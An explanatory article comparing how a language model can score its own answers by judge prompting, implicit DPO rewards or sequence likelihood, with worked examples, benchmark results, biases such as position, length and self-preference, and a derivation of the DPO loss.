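# How a language model can score its own answers: judge prompting, implicit DPO rewards and sequence likelihood compared

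## Three scores from one model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. The same prompt can therefore yield many different answers, some better than others. Developers need to know which are better, both to choose one to show a user and to train the model towards the good ones. For most of the history of chat assistants, they asked people to judge the answers or trained a second model to predict what people would choose. A line of research that grew quickly from 2024 onwards instead uses the model that wrote the answers to score them.

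Developers can use a language model to score its own answers in three ways. They can ask it in words to grade an answer or pick the better of two, which is called judge prompting or LLM-as-a-judge. They can compare the probability the model gives an answer with the probability an earlier version of the model gave it, which is called the implicit reward. Or they can use the model's probability alone, which is called the sequence likelihood. The three scores can disagree. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the first two inside one 7-billion-parameter model and found that the scores conflicted on about half of all answer pairs.

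### Why not ask someone else

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to return a single score for each answer. They then train the chat model to write answers that get high scores.

Preference labels are much cheaper from a language model than from people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 67 US cents for a human label and 6 cents for a model's. The human figure was based on Google Cloud's price per 50 words and excluded the cost of training annotators. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, Lambert (2025) puts the 2026 price of a human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a label from a frontier model at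 under one cent. The price ratio is roughly tenfold in the first estimate and at least a hundredfold in the second, though the two cover different labelling jobs. Lambert also warns that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while machine labels are consistent but have more of it.

Price is a reason to use machine labels, but a developer could buy them from a stronger model instead of having the chat model score itself. The case for self-scoring rests more on the accuracy an outside scorer loses during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why this happens. A reward model learns from answers that the chat model wrote before training began. As training changes the chat model, its answers drift away from the ones the reward model saw, and the scores become less accurate.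 The reward keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, levels off or falls, a problem known as overoptimization.

The formal argument compares the reward model that best fits human preferences on the old answers with the one that best fits them on the new answers. On the new answers, the first model can fit human preferences at most as well as the second, and it typically matches the second only at the very first training step. Collecting more labels on old answers does not close the gap, because the gap is caused by where the data come from. The result assumes that no reward model of the chosen kind can reproduce human preferences exactly, which is a safe assumption.

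In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one network as both the chat model and the scorer, so that every update to the chat model also updates the scorer. A reward model that people train once and then freeze may limit the quality of everything trained on it, and they also hoped that a scorer that keeps learning could exceed that limit.

Self-scoring is one of several remedies, however. Ackermann and colleagues kept the outside reward model and retrained it on the old labels, giving more weight to answers that the current chat model is likely to write. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also keeps a separate reward model and updates it with the chat model's new answers during training. A self-score changes automatically with the model, but whether it changes in the right direction has to be tested.

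### Probabilities, pairs and the DPO loss

Write x for a prompt and y for an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to the last. The model gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the model under training viewed as a probability distribution over answers. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability of −30 is ordinary for a short paragraph and means a chance of about one in ten trillion. Each further token adds zero or a negative number, so the total never rises as an answer gets longer.

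After initial training on bulk text, a chat model usually learns how to respond to users in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. The second, preference training, uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled better (chosen, y_w) and one worse (rejected, y_l). During preference training, developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of that stage, called the reference model.

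To get from pairs to numbers one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all the work in this area uses the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring the first answer to the second depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

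Equal scores give each answer a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 2 raises it to 0.88. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns the score r directly. It is trained to minimise −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the labelled pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score, r_w, above the rejected answer's score, r_l.

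Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the same loss and put a different quantity in the place of r. It rests on the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of an answer, written ρ here:

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

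The loss on one preference pair is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

Here π_θ is the policy with adjustable weights θ, π_ref is the reference model, and training averages the loss over all pairs. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model; Yuan and colleagues used 0.1. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues justified substituting the log-ratio ρ by deriving the substitution from the RLHF objective.

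### One round of iterative DPO

DPO as first published runs once, on a fixed set of preference pairs. Researchers soon got better models by sampling new answers from the updated policy, labelling them and running DPO again. Most of the evidence on self-scoring comes from this method, called iterative DPO.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter open model from Meta, in a loop on answers it wrote and graded itself. For each new prompt, the current model wrote four answers and graded each one three times. The average of the three grades became the answer's score. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, which the researchers discarded if the scores were equal. The first pass produced 3,964 pairs. DPO on those pairs produced the next model, which wrote and graded the answers for the second pass, yielding 6,942 pairs.

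The grading step can change while the rest of the loop stays the same. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, ran much the same loop with the implicit reward as the label, again pairing the best and worst of several samples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, sampled two answers per prompt and labelled the one with the higher implicit reward as chosen. The three signals are therefore interchangeable, which makes it possible to compare them. Published comparisons seldom isolate the signal, though, because most groups also add their own corrections. Chen and colleagues, for instance, penalise long answers and mix some of the original preference data back in.

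### What each signal is and what it needs

**Judge prompting.** Yuan and colleagues, for example, show the model a user's question and one answer and ask it to award up to five points: one for relevance, one for covering a substantial part of the question, one for answering its basic elements usefully, one for being clear, well organised and written from an assistant's point of view, and one for expert quality without padding. The model must justify the total in at most 100 words and end with the score. Scoring one answer at a time is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the model sees two answers and is asked which is better. For pairwise judging, Zhou and colleagues skip the written justification and use the probability the model gives to the token that names the first answer.

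Judge prompting needs no second model and no access to probabilities, only a prompt that the model can follow. A small model may not be able to follow it at first, so both groups included worked examples of judging in the supervised fine-tuning, 1,630 in one case and 2,000 in the other. Pointwise grading with a written justification is the slowest of the signals because the model has to generate text for every answer it grades.

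**The implicit reward.** This is the quantity inside the DPO loss, taken out and used as a score:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The implicit DPO reward measures how much more probable an answer is under the policy than under the reference model. Computing it requires both sets of weights and one pass of the answer through each. If the two models are identical, every answer scores zero. In practice, the policy needs at least one round of preference training before the score carries any information about preferences.

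The formula leaves open which earlier model's log-probability to subtract. Chen and colleagues use the model from the previous round, so their score reflects only what the latest round changed. Kim and colleagues always use the initial supervised fine-tuned model, so their score reflects the change accumulated over all rounds. The two choices are identical in the first round, but from the second round on they can rank the same pair of answers differently.

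**Sequence likelihood** is log π_θ(y | x), either summed over the tokens or divided by their number. Computing it takes only one forward pass, with no judging prompt, second model or preference training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, uses the summed version as its reward but classes it as "LLM-as-a-Judge", so readers can't rely on that label to know which signal a paper studied.

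The implicit DPO reward and sequence likelihood are closely related. The implicit reward is a constant times the answer's log-probability ratio, which is its summed log-probability under the policy minus that under the reference model. Stock phrases and common wording raise an answer's probability under both models, so the subtraction removes much of their effect.

### Two answers, scored five ways

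Suppose a model has written two answers to one question. The numbers below are invented. Answer A is short, answer B is two and a half times as long, and β is 0.1.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 40 | 100 | |
| Policy log-probability (summed) | −30 | −60 | A |
| Policy log-probability per token | −0.75 | −0.60 | B |
| Reference log-probability | −36 | −70 | |
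| Implicit reward | 0.6 | 1.0 | B |
| Pointwise judge, out of 5 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| Pairwise judge, A shown first | 0.70 | 0.30 | A |
| Pairwise judge, A shown second | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |

Summed likelihood puts A far ahead, mostly because A has 60 fewer tokens. Averaging per token reverses the order because B's tokens are slightly more predictable on average. Neither version is the correct one, since the sum measures how likely the whole answer is and the average measures how predictable its tokens are.

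The implicit reward is β times the change in log-probability from the reference model. Preference training made A about 400 times more probable (a log difference of 6) and B about 22,000 times more probable (a log difference of 10). With β = 0.1, the rewards are 0.6 and 1.0, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap of 0.4 into a probability of about 0.60 that B is the better answer. Changing β affects only this confidence, not the ranking. At β = 0.5, the same log-probabilities would give 0.88. Dividing by length, however, would put A ahead here as well, with a change of 0.15 log units per token against 0.10 for B.

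The pointwise judge gives both answers the same score. Under Yuan and colleagues' rule, the pair would be dropped from the training data unless repeated grading broke the tie. The pairwise judge prefers one answer, but which one depends on the order in which they are presented, a known weakness of the method. One fix is to average over the two orders, which gives A a score of (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55 and a narrow win. Zhou and colleagues average over both orders and two wordings of the prompt, for four prompts in all. A stricter fix is to declare a tie whenever the two orders disagree, as they do here.

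A round of DPO on this one pair would therefore push the model towards A, towards B or nowhere, depending on which score is used to label it. The table doesn't show which answer a person would prefer, and finding that out requires a measure from outside the model.

### The yardsticks

Pairwise accuracy is the most direct measure. It is the share of preference pairs with trusted labels in which the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. Guessing gets 50%. If a person had marked B as the better answer in the example above, the implicit reward would be correct on that pair and summed likelihood would not. Yuan and colleagues computed pairwise accuracy from human rankings in Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, with an average of 2.85 ranked answers per instruction. The result depends heavily on the pairs, because every scorer looks more accurate when the rejected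 answers are plainly bad.

RewardBench, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, applies the same count to a fixed public set of pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Using the same pairs makes results from different papers roughly comparable. Most of the answers come from other models or from people, so the model being tested is mostly scoring text it did not write.

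Best-of-N selection is a test closer to actual use. The model writes N answers, and the experimenter takes the one with the highest score and checks how good it is. As Lambert notes, this leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is a way to check whether a signal is useful before spending compute on training. It can also reveal a fault that pairwise accuracy misses. Suppose a score orders most pairs correctly but rates one rare kind of bad answer far too highly. Its pairwise accuracy will still be high, but with N at 64, such an answer will appear fairly often among the samples and be selected.

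The effect of training is harder to measure, and papers rely largely on AlpacaEval 2 to do it. The trained model answers 805 instructions, and a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. GPT-4 Turbo is old by late 2026, so the win rate is useful mainly for comparing training methods applied to the same starting model.

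Judges tend to favour longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this by using a statistical model to predict the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one of the inputs, and then taking the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. Kim and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, for example, gained over 16 percentage points in raw win rate but under 8 in length-controlled win rate, which rose from 7.58% to 15.39%.

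AlpacaEval 2 uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that often appears beside it, has GPT-4 grade the answers out of ten. Both are judge prompting with a larger model as the judge. If a small model trains on its own verdicts and its AlpacaEval score goes up, it may be writing better answers, or it may have moved towards preferences that it and GPT-4 Turbo share as judges. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers themselves. Human labels like these, and tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result, provide evidence that does not depend on another model's judgment.

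## The case for asking the model to judge

A language model can sometimes tell a good answer from a bad one when the two differ in a single detail. *IPO* (Garg, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two short Python functions meant to return Fibonacci numbers. They are identical except that one has an extra line, which returns 2 where the right value is 1. When asked whether each function was correct, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.67 for the working function and 0.35 for the broken one. A score based only on how probable the text is could easily miss the error, because the extra line looks like ordinary code.

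Advocates of judge prompting point to the control it gives developers. A prompt can tell the model to judge an answer by its meaning, and a developer can write down what counts as a good answer and change those criteria without retraining the model. The model can also write out its reasoning before it gives a score. Implicit DPO rewards and sequence likelihood don't offer this control, because a developer can only read off the probabilities the model learned in earlier training.

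The more ambitious claim is that models can recognise quality they can't reliably produce. Many people can see that a proof works without being able to find it, and the difference between these two skills in a language model is called the generation-verification gap. If the gap is large, a model can write several answers, pick out the ones that are better than its average and train on them, but it can't improve this way if its judgments are poor. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats the quality of self-evaluation as the limit on how much any such loop can improve a model. It counts 318 papers on self-evaluation, 82% of them posted in 2026.

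Small models may be better at generating text than at judging it when asked directly, the reverse of the expected gap. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models of 8 billion parameters or fewer an answer and asked them to guess the instruction behind it. They scored the answer by the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. This crude method picked the best of four answers 34.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the best of three judge formats using the same models and 25% for random choice.

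### Getting a score out of a judge

The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Yuan and colleagues compared their additive five-point prompt with one that described five quality levels as a multiple-choice list. The same model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the additive prompt and on 26.6% with the list. The result for the list is far below chance, probably because many answers got equal scores, and a tie can't match a human ranking.

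Other scales work the same way. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes two versions of a prompt that asks for a score from 1 to 9, one of which asks for a short explanation first. Without the explanation, the score is the next token, so a developer can read the probability of each score after one pass through the model. If the model explains first, those probabilities depend on the explanation it writes.

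In pairwise prompting, the model chooses between two answers instead. Under the MT-Bench prompt, which Lambert reproduces, the model must weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain its comparison, and finish with a letter for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that relative judgments are easier than absolute ones for both people and models. But pairwise judging takes more computation, because comparing every pair requires 6 comparisons for four answers and 120 for sixteen, before any repeats. The verdicts can also form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

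Scoring answers one at a time avoids both problems but produces ties. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 judge models to grade answers to 5,000 prompts. The answers came in pairs, and GPT-4 had already marked one in each pair as better. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in 42.5%. Most answers look fairly good in isolation, so the grades bunch near the top of the scale. A ten-point scale spread them out somewhat, cutting ties to 27.1%.

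The grades also change from one run to the next. When Girrbach and colleagues sampled ten grades for each answer, the most consistent models gave their most common grade 70 to 80% of the time, while Llama 3 8B did so only 40 to 50% of the time. Averaging repeated grades, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces the noise but requires generating more text.

Reading the probabilities is cheaper. Suppose the judge would give two answers the same grade, 4 out of 5. For the first answer it puts probability 0.1 on a 3, 0.6 on a 4 and 0.3 on a 5, and for the second it puts 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The printed grades tie, but the averages weighted by probability are 4.2 and 3.8. In general the score is

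$$S(x,y) = \sum_{n} n \; p(n \mid \text{judging prompt}, x, y)$$

where n runs over the grades on the scale. Exact ties almost disappear because the score is no longer a whole number, and it comes out the same on every run.

Garg and colleagues use a simpler version. They ask whether the answer is suitable and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

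They call their method Implicit Preference Optimization, but it is judge prompting and has nothing to do with the implicit DPO reward.

Breaking ties helps only if the probabilities carry information about quality. Girrbach and colleagues tested this on ten sets of preference pairs and broke the remaining ties at random, so that tied pairs were not all counted as wrong. They also tested probes, which are small classifiers trained on the judge's internal activations. The table gives average pairwise accuracy in percent.

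| Judge | Whole number, 1 to 10 | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Phi-4 14B | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | not tested |

The weighted average improved three of the judges by 4 to 6 points but worsened Qwen3 14B by 10. Using the probability of "yes" helped the two general 14-billion-parameter models and slightly hurt the two largest. Prometheus, which had been fine-tuned to grade in one format, could not follow the new prompts. A developer therefore has to check each readout on the model being used. Probes were more consistent, but they need labelled pairs for training, and avoiding that need is part of the reason for self-scoring.

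The weighted average did even better at ranking many answers to one prompt. Girrbach and colleagues collected answers from 22 models to 1,000 prompts and ranked them with a small version of GPT-5. The rank correlation with that ranking was 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B's weighted scores and 0.30 for its whole-number grades. This task is closer to what best-of-N selection requires, though the reference ranking came from another language model.

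### Training the judge along with the writer

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* used Llama 2 70B, which is old by 2026 standards, but later work followed its design. After training on human-written answers alone, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the 1,630 worked examples of judging raised this to 78.7%. Two rounds of training on its own judgments raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues count the supervised stage as the first of three iterations.

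The worked examples accounted for 13.6 of the 16.6 points, and they relied on human labels. An earlier version of the model wrote the evaluations, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators had. Self-training added the other 3 points, measured on 541 held-out examples, where a difference of a point or two can arise by chance. The other measures mostly improved too. Rank correlation with human rankings rose from 0.279 to 0.349 over the two rounds, while the share of top-scored answers that people had also ranked first rose and then fell slightly.

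Even so, the small rise in judging accuracy is interesting because the self-training pairs contained almost nothing that looked like a judging task. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model became better at following instructions, including the instruction to judge. The answers improved much more clearly. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% after the supervised stage to 20.44% after the last round, and the researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 instructions also showed improvement.

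*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses the concern that this loop doesn't train the judge directly, so the answers could soon become too good for it to grade reliably. It adds a third role for the same model, the meta-judge, which compares the model's judgments. In each round, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers picked the answer whose grades varied most and had the model compare its judgments of that answer two at a time. They used the results to rate the judgments with Elo, the rating system used in chess, and made the best and worst judgments a preference pair for DPO. The first two rounds of training used both judgment pairs and answer pairs, and the last two used only answer pairs.

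Length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5%, so most of the gain came from ordinary self-rewarding. It is hard to tell how much the meta-judge contributed, because the gap between the two versions was 2.3 points after the second round, 0.6 after the third and 4.0 after the fourth. A model that misreads the rubric when grading may also misread it when checking the grades.

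Ou and colleagues applied a different method, SERL, to Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. SERL uses pairwise choices and needs no worked examples of judging. The model writes four answers to a prompt, which makes six pairs, and judges each pair four times. An answer's reward is based on its share of wins across the 24 verdicts. Each verdict also earns a reward of +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. Reinforcement learning then updates the model on both answers and verdicts, so its judging changes along with its writing.

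After a few dozen training steps, the length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Without the reward for verdicts, it reached only 54.5%. Ou and colleagues also ran the two earlier methods on the same model, without the supervised judging examples. Self-Rewarding finished at 51.3%, slightly below the starting rate, and Meta-Rewarding at 54.7%. This isn't quite a fair test of the older methods, because Yuan and colleagues' judge relied heavily on those examples, but it suggests that grading answers one at a time depends on them more than choosing between two answers does.

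SERL's weakness is that it rewards consistency rather than accuracy. A judge that always ranked the more confident-sounding answer higher would produce a stable ranking, always agree with it and receive the full reward. Ou and colleagues checked their results on summaries with both GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and got similar verdicts, but both evaluators come from OpenAI and could favor the same kinds of summaries.

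### How capable the judge has to be

Garg and colleagues tested eight small chat models on RewardBench and compared the probability of "yes" with Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The column without mathematics is calculated from their results for chat, code and safety.

| Model | Five-point prompt | Probability of "yes" | The same, without mathematics |
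|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24 | 71 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 60 | 49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 | 77 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 29 | 68 | 76 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 40 | 74 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 78 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 | 78 | 85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 69 | 74 |

Garg and colleagues note that, with the five-point prompt, the models often gave both answers the same grade. A tie counts as a miss, so the prompt's low figures do not mean that the models preferred bad answers. Much of the apparent advantage of reading probabilities therefore comes from removing ties. That advantage shrinks to a few points in Girrbach and colleagues' test, which breaks ties between whole-number grades at random instead of counting them as misses.

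The mathematics results are suspect. Llama 3.2 1B chose the right solution in 88% of pairs, while Qwen2.5 7B, which is far better at mathematics, did so in 56%. Some surface difference between the chosen and rejected solutions probably helped the weaker model. Without mathematics, accuracy rises with model size in both families that have more than one entry, from 66% to 74% for Llama and from 76% to 85% for Qwen. Excluding mathematics also lowers Gemma 2 2B's accuracy to chance.

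Garg and colleagues also used a separate prompt for each category to get these results, selected automatically for accuracy. When they gave Qwen2.5 7B prompts from the wrong categories, its average fell from 77.7% to 58.4%, and its score on mathematics fell to 21.5%. A small model can evidently judge much better than chance, but only with a prompt that suits the task.

RewardBench 2 is a newer and harder test in which the judge has to pick the best of four answers. Wang and colleagues found that their 13 small models averaged 17.3% when grading answers one at a time, 19.7% when comparing pairs and 21.0% when ranking all four together, all below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of this is because models failed to give a usable verdict. OLMo 2 1B scored 1.7% with pairwise prompts, which is too low to be explained by poor judgment alone. Model family mattered as well as size. When grading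 answers one at a time, Qwen3 rose steadily from 16.2% at 0.6 billion parameters to 32.2% at 8 billion, while Llama 3 stayed between 14% and 17% from 1 billion to 8 billion.

Ties can hide how good a judge is, so the percentages here, calculated from Girrbach and colleagues' figures for the five-point scale, cover only the pairs where the judge gave different grades. Llama 3 8B agreed with GPT-4 in 57% of such pairs, as did the 8-billion-parameter version of Selene, a model trained specifically to judge. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, reached 77% and 78%, and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Selene reached 87% and 89%. Agreement did not always rise with size. InternLM2.5 20B, for example, reached only 55%. For whole-number grading, models from 2024 and 2025 seem to become useful judges somewhere between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

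Newer work suggests that the ability appears before any training as a chat model. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only had its initial training on text, a few examples of the scoring format. The model then answered questions and predicted how GPT-5.4 would score each answer from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their measure of success, which they call calibration, is

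$$c = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{9}\,\text{MAE}\right)^2$$

where MAE is the average distance between predicted and actual scores. The untrained model got 0.63 on HelpSteer2, a set of prompts with quality ratings, which corresponds to an error of roughly 1.8 points. On three other benchmarks it got between 0.50 and 0.70.

This is weaker evidence of judging skill than it looks, because a model that always predicted the typical score would also do quite well on this measure. The same applies to the finding that GPT-5.4's score was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time. Chance would be 50% if the scores were spread evenly, but real scores bunch together, so a model could beat 50% just by favoring the common ones. Neither number measures how often the model would rank two of its own answers correctly.

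To bring the ability out, Zhang and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning on the answers with training on the score tokens alone, using 160 examples graded by GPT-5.4. Calibration on HelpSteer2 rose to 0.73. It also rose when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supplied the reference scores, so the model had learned more than GPT-5.4's grading habits. Llama 3 8B, though twice the size of the Qwen model, started lower, at 0.50, and reached 0.75. Each result comes from a single training run, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no people took part in the evaluation.

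### Position and length

SERL counters the order effect in pairwise judging by splitting the verdicts on each pair evenly between the two orders. When Ou and colleagues stopped swapping the order, the judge increasingly favored the second position because the model was training on its own verdicts. The final length-controlled win rate fell from 59.9% to 54.0%.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* goes further than swapping by giving more weight to wins from the less favoured position. If judgments shown first win 60% of comparisons, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place counts 0.6. Neither correction can supply information missing from the judgments. If a judge always chose the first answer, swapping would give every pair an even score, which removes the error but leaves nothing to train on. Garg and colleagues avoided pairwise prompts for this reason. Scoring one answer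 at a time avoids order bias, which is its main advantage besides lower cost.

Length affects both formats. The average length of answers from Yuan and colleagues' model, as measured by AlpacaEval, grew from 1,092 to 2,552 over two rounds of self-training, and they name this as a possible reason for the higher win rates. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* counters this by treating answers with nearly the same grade as equal. If the grades for a prompt run from 1 to 5 and the margin is 20% of that range, the shortest answer above 4.2 becomes the chosen one and the longest answer below 1.8 becomes the rejected one. Over four rounds, average length grew only from 1,899 to 2,003.

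SERL counts a comparison only if the two answers are within about 20% of each other in length, and gives a shorter winner a larger reward. Without this length control, the average summary passed 1,000 tokens within a few training steps. With it, summaries stayed at around 600 tokens, though stories still grew by about a fifth compared with the starting model. Both remedies add a preference for brevity that the developer chose, so the training signal no longer comes only from the model's own judgments.

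### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own writing higher than other readers would. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often tell their own summaries from other writers', and that models better at this favoured their own summaries more. In a self-scoring loop the model wrote all the candidates, so a fixed bonus for its own work would not change the ranking.

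*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposes a cause of self-preference that would not cancel out when a model ranks its own answers. The judges in the study gave higher scores than people did to text with low perplexity, whether or not the judge had written it. Low perplexity means that the judge finds the text easy to predict, which is the same as a high sequence likelihood per token. Some of a model's own answers are more predictable to it than others, so a judge with this bias would rank the more predictable ones higher. To that extent, asking the model to judge would be a slower way to get information that sequence likelihood already provides.

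The usual remedy is to add judges from other model families, which defeats the purpose of self-scoring. Zhang and colleagues take a milder approach, using Claude and Gemini only to test the scores. This check would still miss a preference that all the models share, and large language models trained on similar text may well find the same things familiar.

Familiarity can't fully explain how the judge ranks answers, though. An answer's probability given the question doesn't depend on the grading prompt, yet changing only that prompt lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by 19 points in Garg and colleagues' test. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' worked examples of judging raised agreement with people by 13.6 points but left the quality of the model's answers about the same, with 30.5% wins against 30.9% in a direct comparison. To find out how much of the judge's ranking is familiarity, one would have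 to compute the likelihood and the judge's grade for the same answers, then check whether likelihood still predicts the grade among answers that people rate equally.

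## The case for reading the reward that preference training leaves behind

Judges tend to give higher grades to text they find predictable. The implicit reward is less prone to this bias because it subtracts an earlier model's log-probability from the trained model's. Advocates argue that the difference is a reward learned from the labelled pairs, which would mean that anyone who has run DPO already has a scorer.

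The argument depends on the algebra that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive the DPO loss. Some of its conclusions hold for any model, but others require a perfectly trained one.

### From the training objective to a score

RLHF looks for a policy whose answers earn a high reward but which stays close to the reference model. For a prompt x, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

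The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Without the penalty, the best policy would always write the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model had badly overrated it.

Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they fit into one average. Dividing by −β then turns the maximum into a minimum:

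$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

The next step is to define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π\*, the objective becomes

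$$\min_\pi \; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy being optimised, so only the KL term matters. That term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*, which makes π\* the optimal policy. Taking logarithms of its definition and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because the sum runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens alone. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both:

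$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and replacing π\* with the policy under training gives the DPO loss.

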